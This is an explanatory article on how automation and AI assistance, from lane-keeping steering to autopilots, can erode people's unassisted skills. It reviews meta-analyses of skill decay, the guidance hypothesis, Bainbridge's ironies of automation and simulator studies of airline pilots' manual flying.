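# Skill atrophy under AI assistance, and why shared control hides it

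## What are skill atrophy and shared control?

A driver buys a car with lane-keeping steering, which uses a camera to detect the painted lines and turns the wheel slightly whenever the car drifts towards one. For six years, the system makes small corrections on nearly every motorway trip. Then the car needs a repair, and the garage lends the driver an older one without the system. The driver may steer as well as ever, or may drift about in the lane. The previous six years of driving don't show which to expect, because the driver's own car stayed in its lane throughout with the system's help.

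If the driver has got worse, the loss is a case of skill atrophy, which is a decline in unassisted skill because assistance has replaced practice. Unassisted skill is how well a person performs with the assistance switched off. Assisted performance is how well the person and machine perform together, and it can stay level or even improve while unassisted skill falls. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have written about such losses since the 1960s, under names that include skill degradation, skill erosion and deskilling. They worry because the machine sometimes stops working, for example when a sensor fails or snow covers the lane lines, and the person then has to do the whole job again, usually at a bad moment.

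### Neighbouring problems

These terms are used inconsistently, "deskilling" most of all. In medicine it usually means atrophy. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the loss, through disuse, of a skill the learner previously had, and separates it from never-skilling, where the skill does not form because the machine did the work during training. Berzin and Topol introduced both terms along with a third, mis-skilling, for learning wrong patterns from the machine's errors. Someone who has only driven cars with lane-keeping might do just as badly in the garage's old car as the driver above, but they have not lost a skill, so they need teaching rather than the practice that would help the other driver. The evidence also differs, because according to *AI as Teammate* there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

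One person can have both problems. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that expertise is uneven, so a clinician with long general experience can still meet a condition they know little about. Likewise, a driver with thirty years' experience may never have learned to recover from a skid. Lacking a skill is not always harmful. Ke and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI as Teammate*, give the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread and who never learned to operate without it, but do not need to.

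Economists use "deskilling" to describe a change in jobs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the word this way in its Economic Index (2026). The tasks that Claude covers require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for the economy as a whole, so removing them would make the average job less demanding. Anthropic did not predict that this would happen. If an employer gives a technical writer's hard drafting to Claude, the job is deskilled immediately, but the writer can still draft as well as before. The writer's own skill may atrophy later.

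A lapse of attention is also different from skill atrophy, though the two can look much the same from outside. Suppose a car has been steering itself while the driver looks at a phone, and it hands back control just before a bend. The driver reacts late and runs wide because they had lost track of the road, but they might have taken the bend well with ten seconds' warning. Slow or clumsy takeovers are therefore poor evidence of atrophy unless the researcher also tests the same people when they are alert and ready.

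### What would prove atrophy

A convincing study would test people with the assistance switched off, let them work with it for months or years, and then test them again with it off. A comparison group would take the same two tests but do the task by hand in between. The first test would show that people had the skill to lose, and the comparison group would account for other changes over the period, such as aging or a harder second test. Assigning people to the groups at random would be better still, because those who choose to rely on assistance may have been weaker operators to begin with. Few researchers have run such a study, because one group has to go without the assistance for a long time, so much of the evidence on atrophy is correlational.

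A disputed result from medicine shows why studies of skill atrophy need a good comparison. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using an AI aid in other procedures. The rate at which the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study rightly measured unassisted performance in both periods, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment, reports that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. Results from comparable clinics that didn't use the aid over the same months would have given some idea of how much the rate changes on its own.

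*AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the three skill failures because people start to do worse in assessments that used to show they were competent. This seems right where people are tested with the assistance off, but nobody gives such tests to drivers who use lane-keeping.

### Sharing control and trading it

How much practice the assistance displaces depends partly on how the person and the machine divide the work. The standard distinction comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which dealt with remotely operated undersea machines. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they hand the task back and forth. Some later researchers add that either party must be able to do the task alone under the right conditions. A buzzer that sounds when a car leaves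 its lane is not shared control, because the driver still does all the steering.

Lane-keeping steering is the clearest everyday example of shared control, since the driver and an electric motor turn the wheel together. With traded control, the clearest example is an autopilot, which flies the plane at the altitude and heading the pilot sets. The pilot monitors the flight until it is time to take the controls back.

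Driver assistance that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision is closer to the autopilot than its usual classification suggests. While the car does all the steering and the driver only watches, the two are trading control, even if each turn is brief. People often call this shared control because the driver has to stay ready and remains responsible. A car can also combine shared and traded control. With lane-keeping on and adaptive cruise control holding the distance to the car ahead, the driver shares the steering but has handed the pedals over to the car.

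Electronic stability control in cars and the flight protections in modern airliners are harder to classify. Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. The driver keeps steering, so person and machine act at the same time, but a driver cannot brake one wheel alone, so this is not shared control on the stricter definition. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Flight protections are the part of the software that keeps the aircraft within set limits whatever the pilot does with the stick, for instance by preventing a stall. A pilot could stay within those limits unaided, so it seems fair to count the protections as shared control, even if they do not intervene for most of a flight.

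A computer that shares control can relieve the person of work, or it can extend what the person is able to do. Lane-keeping relieves and stability control extends. For atrophy this matters a good deal, because a machine that does what nobody could do by hand does not directly take anyone's practice away. (It may do so indirectly. A driver whose car hardly ever skids gets little practice at catching skids.)

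### Blending

Robotics papers often call shared control "shared autonomy", and commonly write it as a weighted average of two commands, which they call blending:

executed command = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The assistance level, α, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose a bend requires 10 degrees of steering. The machine commands 10 degrees, the driver commands only 4, and α is 0.75. The car then steers 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 degrees. Without assistance, it would have steered 4 degrees and run wide. Someone who knows only that the car steered 8.5 degrees can't tell from this that the driver commanded 4.

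*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) used this formula to unify many kinds of assistance for people who operate robots remotely, from gentle pushes away from obstacles to a robot that completes the grasp by itself. The value of α can change from moment to moment. It might rise as the robot becomes more confident about which object the person is reaching for, or it might jump between 0 and 1, which is traded control. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some influence over the robot.

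The formula fits some machines better than others. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies it to steer-by-wire cars, which have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The road wheels can turn to a different angle from the one the driver sets, and the driver need not feel any force from the machine. When a motor is attached to an ordinary steering column, its turning force adds to the driver's. The driver can feel the motor and resist it by stiffening their arms. The weighted average is at best an approximation for this arrangement.

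Li and colleagues also assumed that their simulated driver learns how the controller behaves and plans its own steering around it. If real drivers do this, their skill is harder to measure, because the driver in the example who turned the wheel 4 degrees may have been able to judge the bend but learned that a small turn is enough in this car. A recording of what people do with the assistance on therefore can't replace a test with it off.

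### Older automation and AI

Much of this equipment is not AI in the current sense. Conventional autopilots, stability control and flight protections follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, and the same inputs always produce the same commands. Current AI systems get their behaviour from training on data. Some products use both methods, such as a lane-keeping system that finds the lines with a trained neural network and then steers by a fixed rule.

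Evidence from the older systems is still relevant to AI, because atrophy comes from what the person stops practising. A driver who no longer corrects small drifts misses the same practice whichever kind of software makes the corrections. Pilots have also flown with autopilots for decades, long enough for a slow decline to show, while no one has used a recent AI assistant for nearly that long.

The inference is weaker for cognitive skills, such as keeping track of position, planning the next step and recognising faults. A conventional autopilot leaves much of this work to the pilot, whereas an AI assistant can do a good part of it. AI may well cause larger skill losses than the older evidence suggests, but that evidence cannot establish this.

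### Three claims

Operators under shared control may be unable to tell their own inputs from the machine's corrections (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, *Proximal State Nudging*, 2026), and so may not notice that they are getting worse. This worry combines three claims. The first, decline, is that people who work with an assisting machine lose unassisted skill, and lose more of it than people who keep practising by hand. The second, misattribution, is that they credit themselves with what the machine did, or credit the machine with what they did. Psychologists connect this with the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are producing an outcome. The third, concealment, is that people fail to notice the decline because they misattribute the results.

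The claim that misattribution conceals decline needs its own evidence, because either can occur without the other. A driver might know that the motor does most of the steering and still not know how poor their own steering has become, because they have never driven without it. A driver might also take credit for the motor's work on the first day, before any skill has had time to fade. To support concealment, a study would have to measure decline and misattribution in the same people and find that those who misattribute more are slower to notice their own decline. The evidence would be stronger still if people noticed the decline after someone showed them which corrections were theirs and which were the machine's.

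## Why do people lose unassisted skill when a machine helps?

The simplest explanation is disuse, since people get worse at things they stop doing. Each time lane-keeping steering corrects a drift, the driver misses a chance to practice noticing the drift and turning the wheel. Skill may also decline because the machine hides errors that people would otherwise learn from, or because people put in less effort or pay less attention without meaning to. Disuse has by far the most evidence, but nearly all of it comes from people who gave up a task completely rather than continuing with help.

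### Disuse

To measure skill loss through disuse, psychologists train people, test them, keep them away from the task for a while and then test them again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results of this kind from 53 articles. To compare the losses on one scale, they subtracted the average score at the end of training from the average on the later test, then divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This effect size, d, is negative when people got worse. A d of −1 means the average person has dropped to a level that about 84% of people beat when training ended.

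Their abstract reports almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of −1.4 after more than a year without practice. They also calculated an average for each length of disuse after dropping 11 outliers, and those averages do not rise as steadily. Tatel's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies published up to 1998 but kept only skills that involve physical movement. The table gives both sets of averages, with the number of results behind each in brackets. Tatel's figures are for accuracy.

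| Time without practice | All skills, 1998 analysis | Movement skills only, Tatel's repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
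| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 averages, people lost about as much skill after a week or less without practice as after six months to a year, which is hard to believe of a skill like steering. Tatel's averages look more plausible, with little loss in the first week and a large loss after six months, though the averages for the longer intervals are based on very few results. The 1998 analysis mixed movement skills with tasks that depend mostly on remembered facts, which probably explains much of the difference.

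Tatel then analysed studies from all years. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse and speed by 0.06. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Tatel calculates that someone who finished training more accurate than 90% of the group would be at about the 61st percentile after 9 to 12 months.

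These rates are uncertain. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of −0.38 across 111 results, and no clear linear link between the loss and the length of disuse. According to *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), there is still no definitive answer to how much skill survives disuse. Of the 493 intervals in Tatel's main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel excluded the two longest, of five and ten years, from the monthly rates because they were so far from the rest. The rates are therefore based on gaps of two years or less, which makes them a poor guide for a driver who has used lane-keeping assistance for six years.

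That driver also never stopped driving, and Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to do the task during the gap. Someone who still does part of the steering should therefore lose less skill than someone who does none. Long experience probably helps too. A review of skill retention by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes a tracking experiment in which rehearsal during the gap mattered less the more initial training people had, and made no difference after ten days of training. Most drivers have years of practice. For both reasons, a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month is probably too pessimistic for lane-keeping.

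People who return to a task often do poorly on the first attempt and then improve quickly. Tatel points out that many studies average over several attempts, which makes the initial loss look smaller than it is. The driver in the borrowed car can relearn over a few miles of quiet motorway, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects close to the ground has only one attempt.

### Why some skills fade faster

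In the analysis by Arthur and colleagues, cognitive tasks showed more loss (−1.15) than physical ones (−0.75). A machine that plans a route or diagnoses a fault may therefore be taking over the kind of skill that is more easily lost. However, the comparison is between different studies, and their participants may have differed in more than the type of task they learned.

Other predictions about which skills fade have held up poorly. Older reviews held that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, better than fixed sequences, such as the checks before a flight. The reasoning was that a single attempt at a continuous task already contains many repetitions. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with greater loss on continuous tasks (−1.04) than on fixed sequences (−0.71). Tatel found no difference in accuracy between the two, but did find that people tended to retain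 complex tasks better than simple ones. That seems at odds with the idea that mental work is what fades, although every task in that dataset involved movement.

How fast a skill fades may matter less than whether the person still uses it elsewhere. Lane-keeping assistance mostly replaces small steering corrections on large roads, and drivers still steer by hand through town. A driver who follows satellite navigation on every trip doesn't practise finding the way at all. This driver would lose more skill at route-finding than at steering, even if both faded equally fast when unused.

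### Lost error signals

Shared control may also change what people learn from the practice they still get. Someone steering alone turns the wheel, sees where the car goes, and adjusts. With lane-keeping on, the motor may correct a poor turn before the driver sees any result, leaving them nothing to adjust. The driver may also come to rely on the correction, waiting for the gentle pull on the wheel instead of watching the lane line. When the system is off, such a driver loses the pull and has to steer by the line they had been ignoring.

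In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed a general version of this idea, now known as the guidance hypothesis. The hypothesis is that frequent feedback improves performance during practice, but learners come to depend on it and do worse after it stops. They reviewed experiments in which a researcher told people after an attempt how far off they had been. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) describe how people who received feedback on only 10% of attempts were less accurate during training than people who received it every time, but more accurate on a later test without feedback. They favour the explanation that people who always receive feedback never learn to detect their own errors.

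Schmidt and Shapiro themselves pointed out a serious flaw in the early experiments. Everyone received feedback ten times, so people who got it on 10% of attempts had practised ten times as much as people who got it on every attempt. They then gave two groups of students the same amount of practice at moving a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group heard its time after every attempt and the other after every third. Two days later, without feedback, the group that had heard its time less often made slightly smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of their other experiments favoured the hypothesis more clearly.

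Later meta-analyses have given the hypothesis little support. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or afterwards. They judged the studies far too small to settle the question. In a preregistered analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, the benefit of less feedback was larger on delayed tests (0.21 standard deviations) than on immediate ones (0.06). The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but this one could easily be due to chance.

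These results are only weak evidence about shared control, because hearing a score after an attempt is a much weaker form of help than having a motor push the wheel during it. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared physical guidance with spoken feedback and took their results as support for the hypothesis. Li, Patoglu and O'Malley ran the most direct test in *Negative Efficacy of Fixed Gain Error Reducing Shared Control for Training* (2009). People learned to hit targets in a virtual environment, some alone and some with a controller that added a force to reduce their errors. After a month of training, those who had practised with the controller were worse at the task without it. The result is striking partly because the same researchers had tried to explain why this kind of help improves training three years earlier,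 in *Shared Control for Training in Virtual Environments* (2006).

An experiment with surgical robots supports the same conclusion. In *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification in a Virtual Surgical Robotic Training*, forty novices practised moving a ring along a wire for five days. The robot pushed some of them towards the correct path, pushed others away from it, and applied no force to the rest. On the last day, the group the robot had guided did worst on a combined measure of speed and error. The group it had pushed off course improved most over the training.

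All these experiments tested learners, so strictly speaking they are evidence of never-skilling. A driver who learned to steer long before lane-keeping existed can already detect a drift. The guidance hypothesis can explain atrophy only if people can lose this ability in the same way that novices fail to learn it, which these experiments did not test.

### Slacking

People can also contribute less while the machine is helping. Reinkensmeyer and colleagues, who build robots that help people move their limbs after a stroke, found that patients tended to push less as the robot pushed more. They called this "slacking", but the word does not imply laziness, because the nervous system seems to reduce effort automatically whenever a movement is going well enough.

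Their models treat movement as a trade-off between error and effort. In a simple form:

next push = f × current push + g × shortfall

The shortfall is the force missing from the last movement. The number f is slightly less than 1, so the push fades a little each time unless an error renews it, and g sets how strongly the person reacts to an error. If f is 0.9 and g is 0.4, a person working alone will settle at 80% of the force the movement needs. At that level, the push loses 8 percentage points between attempts, and the reaction to the 20-point shortfall (0.4 × 20) adds 8 back.

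A robot that increases its push after every shortfall and never eases off will keep adding force until no shortfall remains. The person then has no error to react to, so their push keeps fading and the robot makes up the difference, until the robot is doing all the work and the movement is perfect. Reinkensmeyer's group saw something close to this in stroke patients using a robotic arm support. When the controller kept learning how much help each arm needed, the patients let it take over much of the lifting.

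Slacking differs from atrophy because it should reverse quickly. If someone switches the robot off, the shortfall returns at once, and the same equation predicts that the person will be pushing properly again within a few attempts. Slacking matters for atrophy because it increases disuse. If an engineer sets a steering assistant to do a third of the work, the driver may be practising less than the two thirds the engineer assumes. It is uncertain how far this applies to driving, since lifting a weak arm takes far more effort than turning a steering wheel.

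### Drifting attention and Bainbridge's argument

With traded control, the machine does the task while the person watches, so there may be no movement left to slack on. Watching can still be good practice, because a pilot who follows what the autopilot is doing and predicts its next turn is mentally rehearsing the navigation. Arthur and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which such mental practice helped people retain skills, especially cognitive ones. The rehearsal stops when attention drifts, as airline pilots' attention often does on autopilot. Drifting attention is therefore a plausible reason why someone could spend thousands of hours beside a working machine and still lose the cognitive part of the job. This is the least tested of these explanations. Experiments on attention usually measure whether people miss something while the machine is running, which is weak evidence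 of how well they could do the job alone a year later.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge combined attention and disuse in a single argument. Designers automate a plant because they regard operators as unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Taking over requires manual skill and an up-to-date understanding of the plant, and the operator has had little chance to maintain either. A takeover also tends to come when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than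 was needed to run the plant by hand.

Improving the machine can leave its operator less prepared for failures, because rarer failures give the operator less practice at handling them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also noticed that the operators of her time relied on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would not have.

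This doesn't show that automation makes plants less safe overall. Operators may handle each takeover worse than before, but there could still be fewer accidents if takeovers become rare enough. The argument is about which moments are left to the person, and it applies almost unchanged to lane-keeping, because the camera loses the lines in snow, heavy rain or low sun, when the driver cannot see them well either.

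### The reliance loop

So far, the machine's share of the work has been something that designers set. In practice people often choose how much help to use, and their choice may depend on how skilled they feel. Pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence in doing it, so they leave the autopilot on, which gives them still less practice. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, turned this vicious circle into a mathematical model. In words, its first equation is:

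change in skill = r × (1 − x) × (ceiling − skill) − μ × x × skill

Here x is reliance, the share of steps the person hands to the machine. The first half of the equation is learning from the steps the person still does, which slows as skill nears its ceiling. The second half is loss through the steps they hand over. If learning and loss are equally fast (r = μ), skill settles at a fraction 1 − x of its ceiling, so a person who hands over three quarters of the steps ends up with a quarter of the skill they could have.

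In a second equation, reliance rises when the machine is available and the person's skill has fallen below a threshold, and it falls when the machine is absent. Together the two equations produce a tipping point. With the values Krakauer chose, a skilled person stays skilled until the machine's availability, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes 0.87. Skill then collapses to about 0.07 and does not recover until availability drops below 0.38. Between those two levels, one person can stay skilled while another with the same machine becomes dependent, because the first was better at the task when they started using the machine.

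The thresholds come from the chosen values, not from measurements. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect, and proposes testing for them by raising and then lowering the availability of a tool for the same people. The estimated rates of loss are also doubtful. Krakauer fitted smooth curves to the results of Arthur and colleagues and got half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones, but the averages in the table above do not follow a smooth curve.

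Some evidence suggests that relying on a machine weakens skill, and not just that less skilled people rely on machines more. In a study of satellite navigation that Krakauer cites, the drivers who used it more had a greater decline in spatial memory over three years, and they had not started out with a worse sense of direction. The follow-up had only thirteen drivers.

The loop is also hard to reconcile with the claim that shared control hides skill loss, because confidence falls only if people notice that they are getting worse. A driver who thinks they are keeping the car steady by themselves has no reason to lose confidence, so the loop doesn't start. Their skill can still fade through disuse, but without falling confidence adding to the decline. Krakauer's model doesn't capture this because reliance in it depends on a person's actual skill rather than the skill they think they have.

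### Assistance as practice

Some researchers hold that assistance can build skill. Beginners who make large errors may learn little from them except that they failed, and a machine that keeps them near the right path lets them feel what a good attempt is like. In the ring-and-wire experiment, guidance did worst overall but helped more when people had started with large path errors, which gives this view some support. Help may also keep people at a task they would otherwise give up.

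Gutwin and colleagues tested this worry in 2016 by having novices play a first-person shooter over several days, some with aiming assistance that helped bring their shots onto the target and some without. Under the guidance hypothesis, the assisted players should have been worse once the help was gone, but they had improved about as much as the others. This may be because they still did most of the task themselves, spotting each target and bringing the sights close to it. Li, Patoglu and O'Malley's controller, by contrast, applied the same correction rule throughout training, however good the learner had become.

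The game study is good evidence that beginners can still learn while getting help. It is weaker evidence about atrophy, because the players had little skill to lose and played for days rather than years.

Much of the disagreement is about what people would have done without the machine. A nervous driver who would otherwise avoid motorways may get more steering practice with lane-keeping than without it, even if the motor does half the work. A commuter who would drive the same road every day anyway gets less practice with it than without it. Even with the same car and settings, one of them could plausibly improve while the other gets worse.

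## What do tests of airline pilots show?

Simulators let researchers switch off a pilot's automation safely, so airline pilots are one of the best groups to test for skill atrophy. In the tests so far, pilots with little recent practice flew less precisely by hand, though most still flew acceptably. They made more serious mistakes when they had to keep track of the flight without the computer that normally does it. Most of the tests have no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it is hard to say how much their skills had declined.

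### Four months without flying

Much of the later research starts from an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971. They taught two groups to fly by instruments in a simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested everyone again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up well, and any loss of precision was too small to matter in operation. However, people forgot enough of the procedures for it to matter.

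Today's airline pilots never stop flying, so this result may not apply to them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe two ways pilots can still keep in practice. Many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then. Pilots are also supposed to check the automation's work as it goes along, for example by roughly calculating for themselves where to begin the descent. The researchers expected hand-eye skills to survive even with little practice, but cognitive skills to survive only in pilots who really followed what the computer was doing.

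### Flying a 747 by hand

Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged 17,844 flying hours. In a simulator, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away.

The pilots flew with three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the plane and an autothrottle set the engine power. At the middle level, the autothrottle stayed on, but the pilots moved the controls themselves, following a flight director, a display that shows what control movements to make. At the lowest level, they flew on "raw data", working out the movements from the basic instruments without a flight director. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two said the same about flying with everything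 off.

Pilots made an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the instrument's needle reached the end of its scale. The table shows how many assignments the pilots missed. They used the autopilot only for the arrival.

| Assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
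| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: vertical path | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

The only significant difference was in speed on the missed approach, which is a busy few minutes. The paper's text seems to reverse the two conditions, but its table is clear. The researchers concluded that hand-eye skills were largely intact, with some rust. That seems fair for the arrival and approach, but it is generous for the missed approach, where pilots missed more than a third of their speed assignments.

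### Navigating without the computer

In the next test, the pilots flew without the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the plane's position along it and shows both on a map. They had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground instead. All 16 had learned to do this in early training, but none still practised it.

Only one pilot finished without an error. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who still cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

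The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. They made mistakes later, when they needed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. The computer normally does most of this for them.

### Hidden failures

Casner and colleagues then tested whether pilots could recognise faults. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. They introduced an error into the pilot's own altimeter and later into the pilot's heading indicator, but left the other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit working. Finally, they blocked the airspeed sensors, so that every airspeed indicator was wrong.

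With one exception, the pilots said aloud each time that something was wrong, but they were less good at acting on it. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. These twelve included all five pilots who had not compared it with the other altimeters. Only nine pilots worked out what was wrong with the heading indicator.

When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, a sign that the wings were close to losing lift. Eight pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, but the other eight had between four and thirteen. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, and only five added engine power.

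Seven pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other nine. The researchers suggest that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, and that this does not prepare pilots for others. The training may still have helped a little, since a comparison this small would easily miss a modest benefit.

### Wandering thoughts

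About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated to the flight. With the autopilot on, they reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew on raw data.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also tended to get more stall warnings after the airspeed failure (0.76). Wandering thoughts had no significant correlation with errors in hand flying. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if they let it work alone.

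This is some of the only direct evidence that drifting attention leads to skill loss, but it is weak. With 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. The questions also covered only the pilots' thoughts that day, rather than their habits over years. Being tired or bored during the roughly five-hour session might have made a pilot's mind wander and also caused more mistakes. To show that drifting attention causes skill loss, researchers would have to have some pilots follow the computer more closely for several months, then test them against pilots who had carried on as usual.

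### The missing baseline

A more basic problem is that nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation. They remembered plenty of training in beacon navigation, but they may have made mistakes at it even then. Three of the 16 did not recall much early training with puzzling instrument readings, so their difficulties may not reflect lost skill. Flying without a reliable airspeed reading is hard for anyone. A comparison group of pilots from older, less automated aircraft would have given some idea of how many good pilots set off the stall warning anyway.

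The missing baseline also weakens the finding that cognitive skills fade more than hand-eye skills. The pilots made more errors in navigation than in hand flying, but navigating by beacons may always have been more error-prone. The 1971 experiment makes decline the more likely explanation, because it tested people before and after. Volunteers may also differ from other pilots. If pilots who doubt their own flying tend to avoid such studies, then pilots' skills in general are worse than these results suggest.

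Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, wrongly credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills decline by about 30% over four months without practice. Their study reports no such decline and could not have measured one. The four months probably come from the 1971 experiment, which their paper describes, and the 30% from their estimate of how much of the variation in navigation errors was associated with wandering thoughts. Leonidov uses this supposed rate of decline in a formula for how often pilots should train. At that rate, a pilot would fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80% of full skill in two and a half months.

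### Recent practice and precision

Other researchers measured hand flying in finer detail and found more problems. Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009; main results published with colleagues in 2010), tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fares airline. In a simulator, they flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a crosswind. The cloud was lower than reported, so they could not see the runway and also had to fly a missed approach.

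An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted, and 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. All of them had passed their annual licence check just before the test, so it compared pilots who were warmed up and officially competent.

The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted how well they flew, but their total flying hours did not. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours). Ebbatson compared practice with more than seventy measures of performance, so a few of the weaker relationships are probably due to chance, but the one for airspeed is too strong to dismiss that way. It is harder to tell whether practice made the pilots better, since those who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

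Comparing long-haul and short-haul pilots partly avoids this problem, because long-haul pilots get few landings whatever they prefer. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 57 pilots at a large European airline, almost all picked at random instead of recruited as volunteers. The long-haul pilots were captains who averaged 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month, while the short-haul pilots were first officers with about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. The autopilot failed late in the flight, so the pilots had to fly the approach and landing on raw data.

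Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The first officers flew better despite having less experience, which fits the idea that recent practice matters more than experience. But the captains were 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft, and had spent their last two simulator sessions mostly on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

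*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) addressed some of this by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, also including long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, but the long-haul and short-haul groups still flew different aircraft. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul was the strongest predictor of how closely they kept to the approach path, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or the time since flight school.

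Haslbeck and Hoermann claim in their subtitle that automation erodes these skills, but their comparison doesn't establish that. Both groups flew highly automated aircraft and differed mainly in how often they landed. A long-haul pilot would land rarely even in a plane with no autopilot. An older experiment by Veillette (1995) is closer to a test of automation itself. As Haslbeck and colleagues describe it, pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones.

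### How far the findings conflict

Casner and colleagues found hand flying largely intact, while the European researchers found it eroded. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how they scored it. In the 747 study, a pilot counted as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues used the licence limit of one dot, which is well short of the end, and also averaged smaller deviations along the whole approach. A pilot could fly noticeably worse than a colleague on that average and still make no error under the 747 study's scoring.

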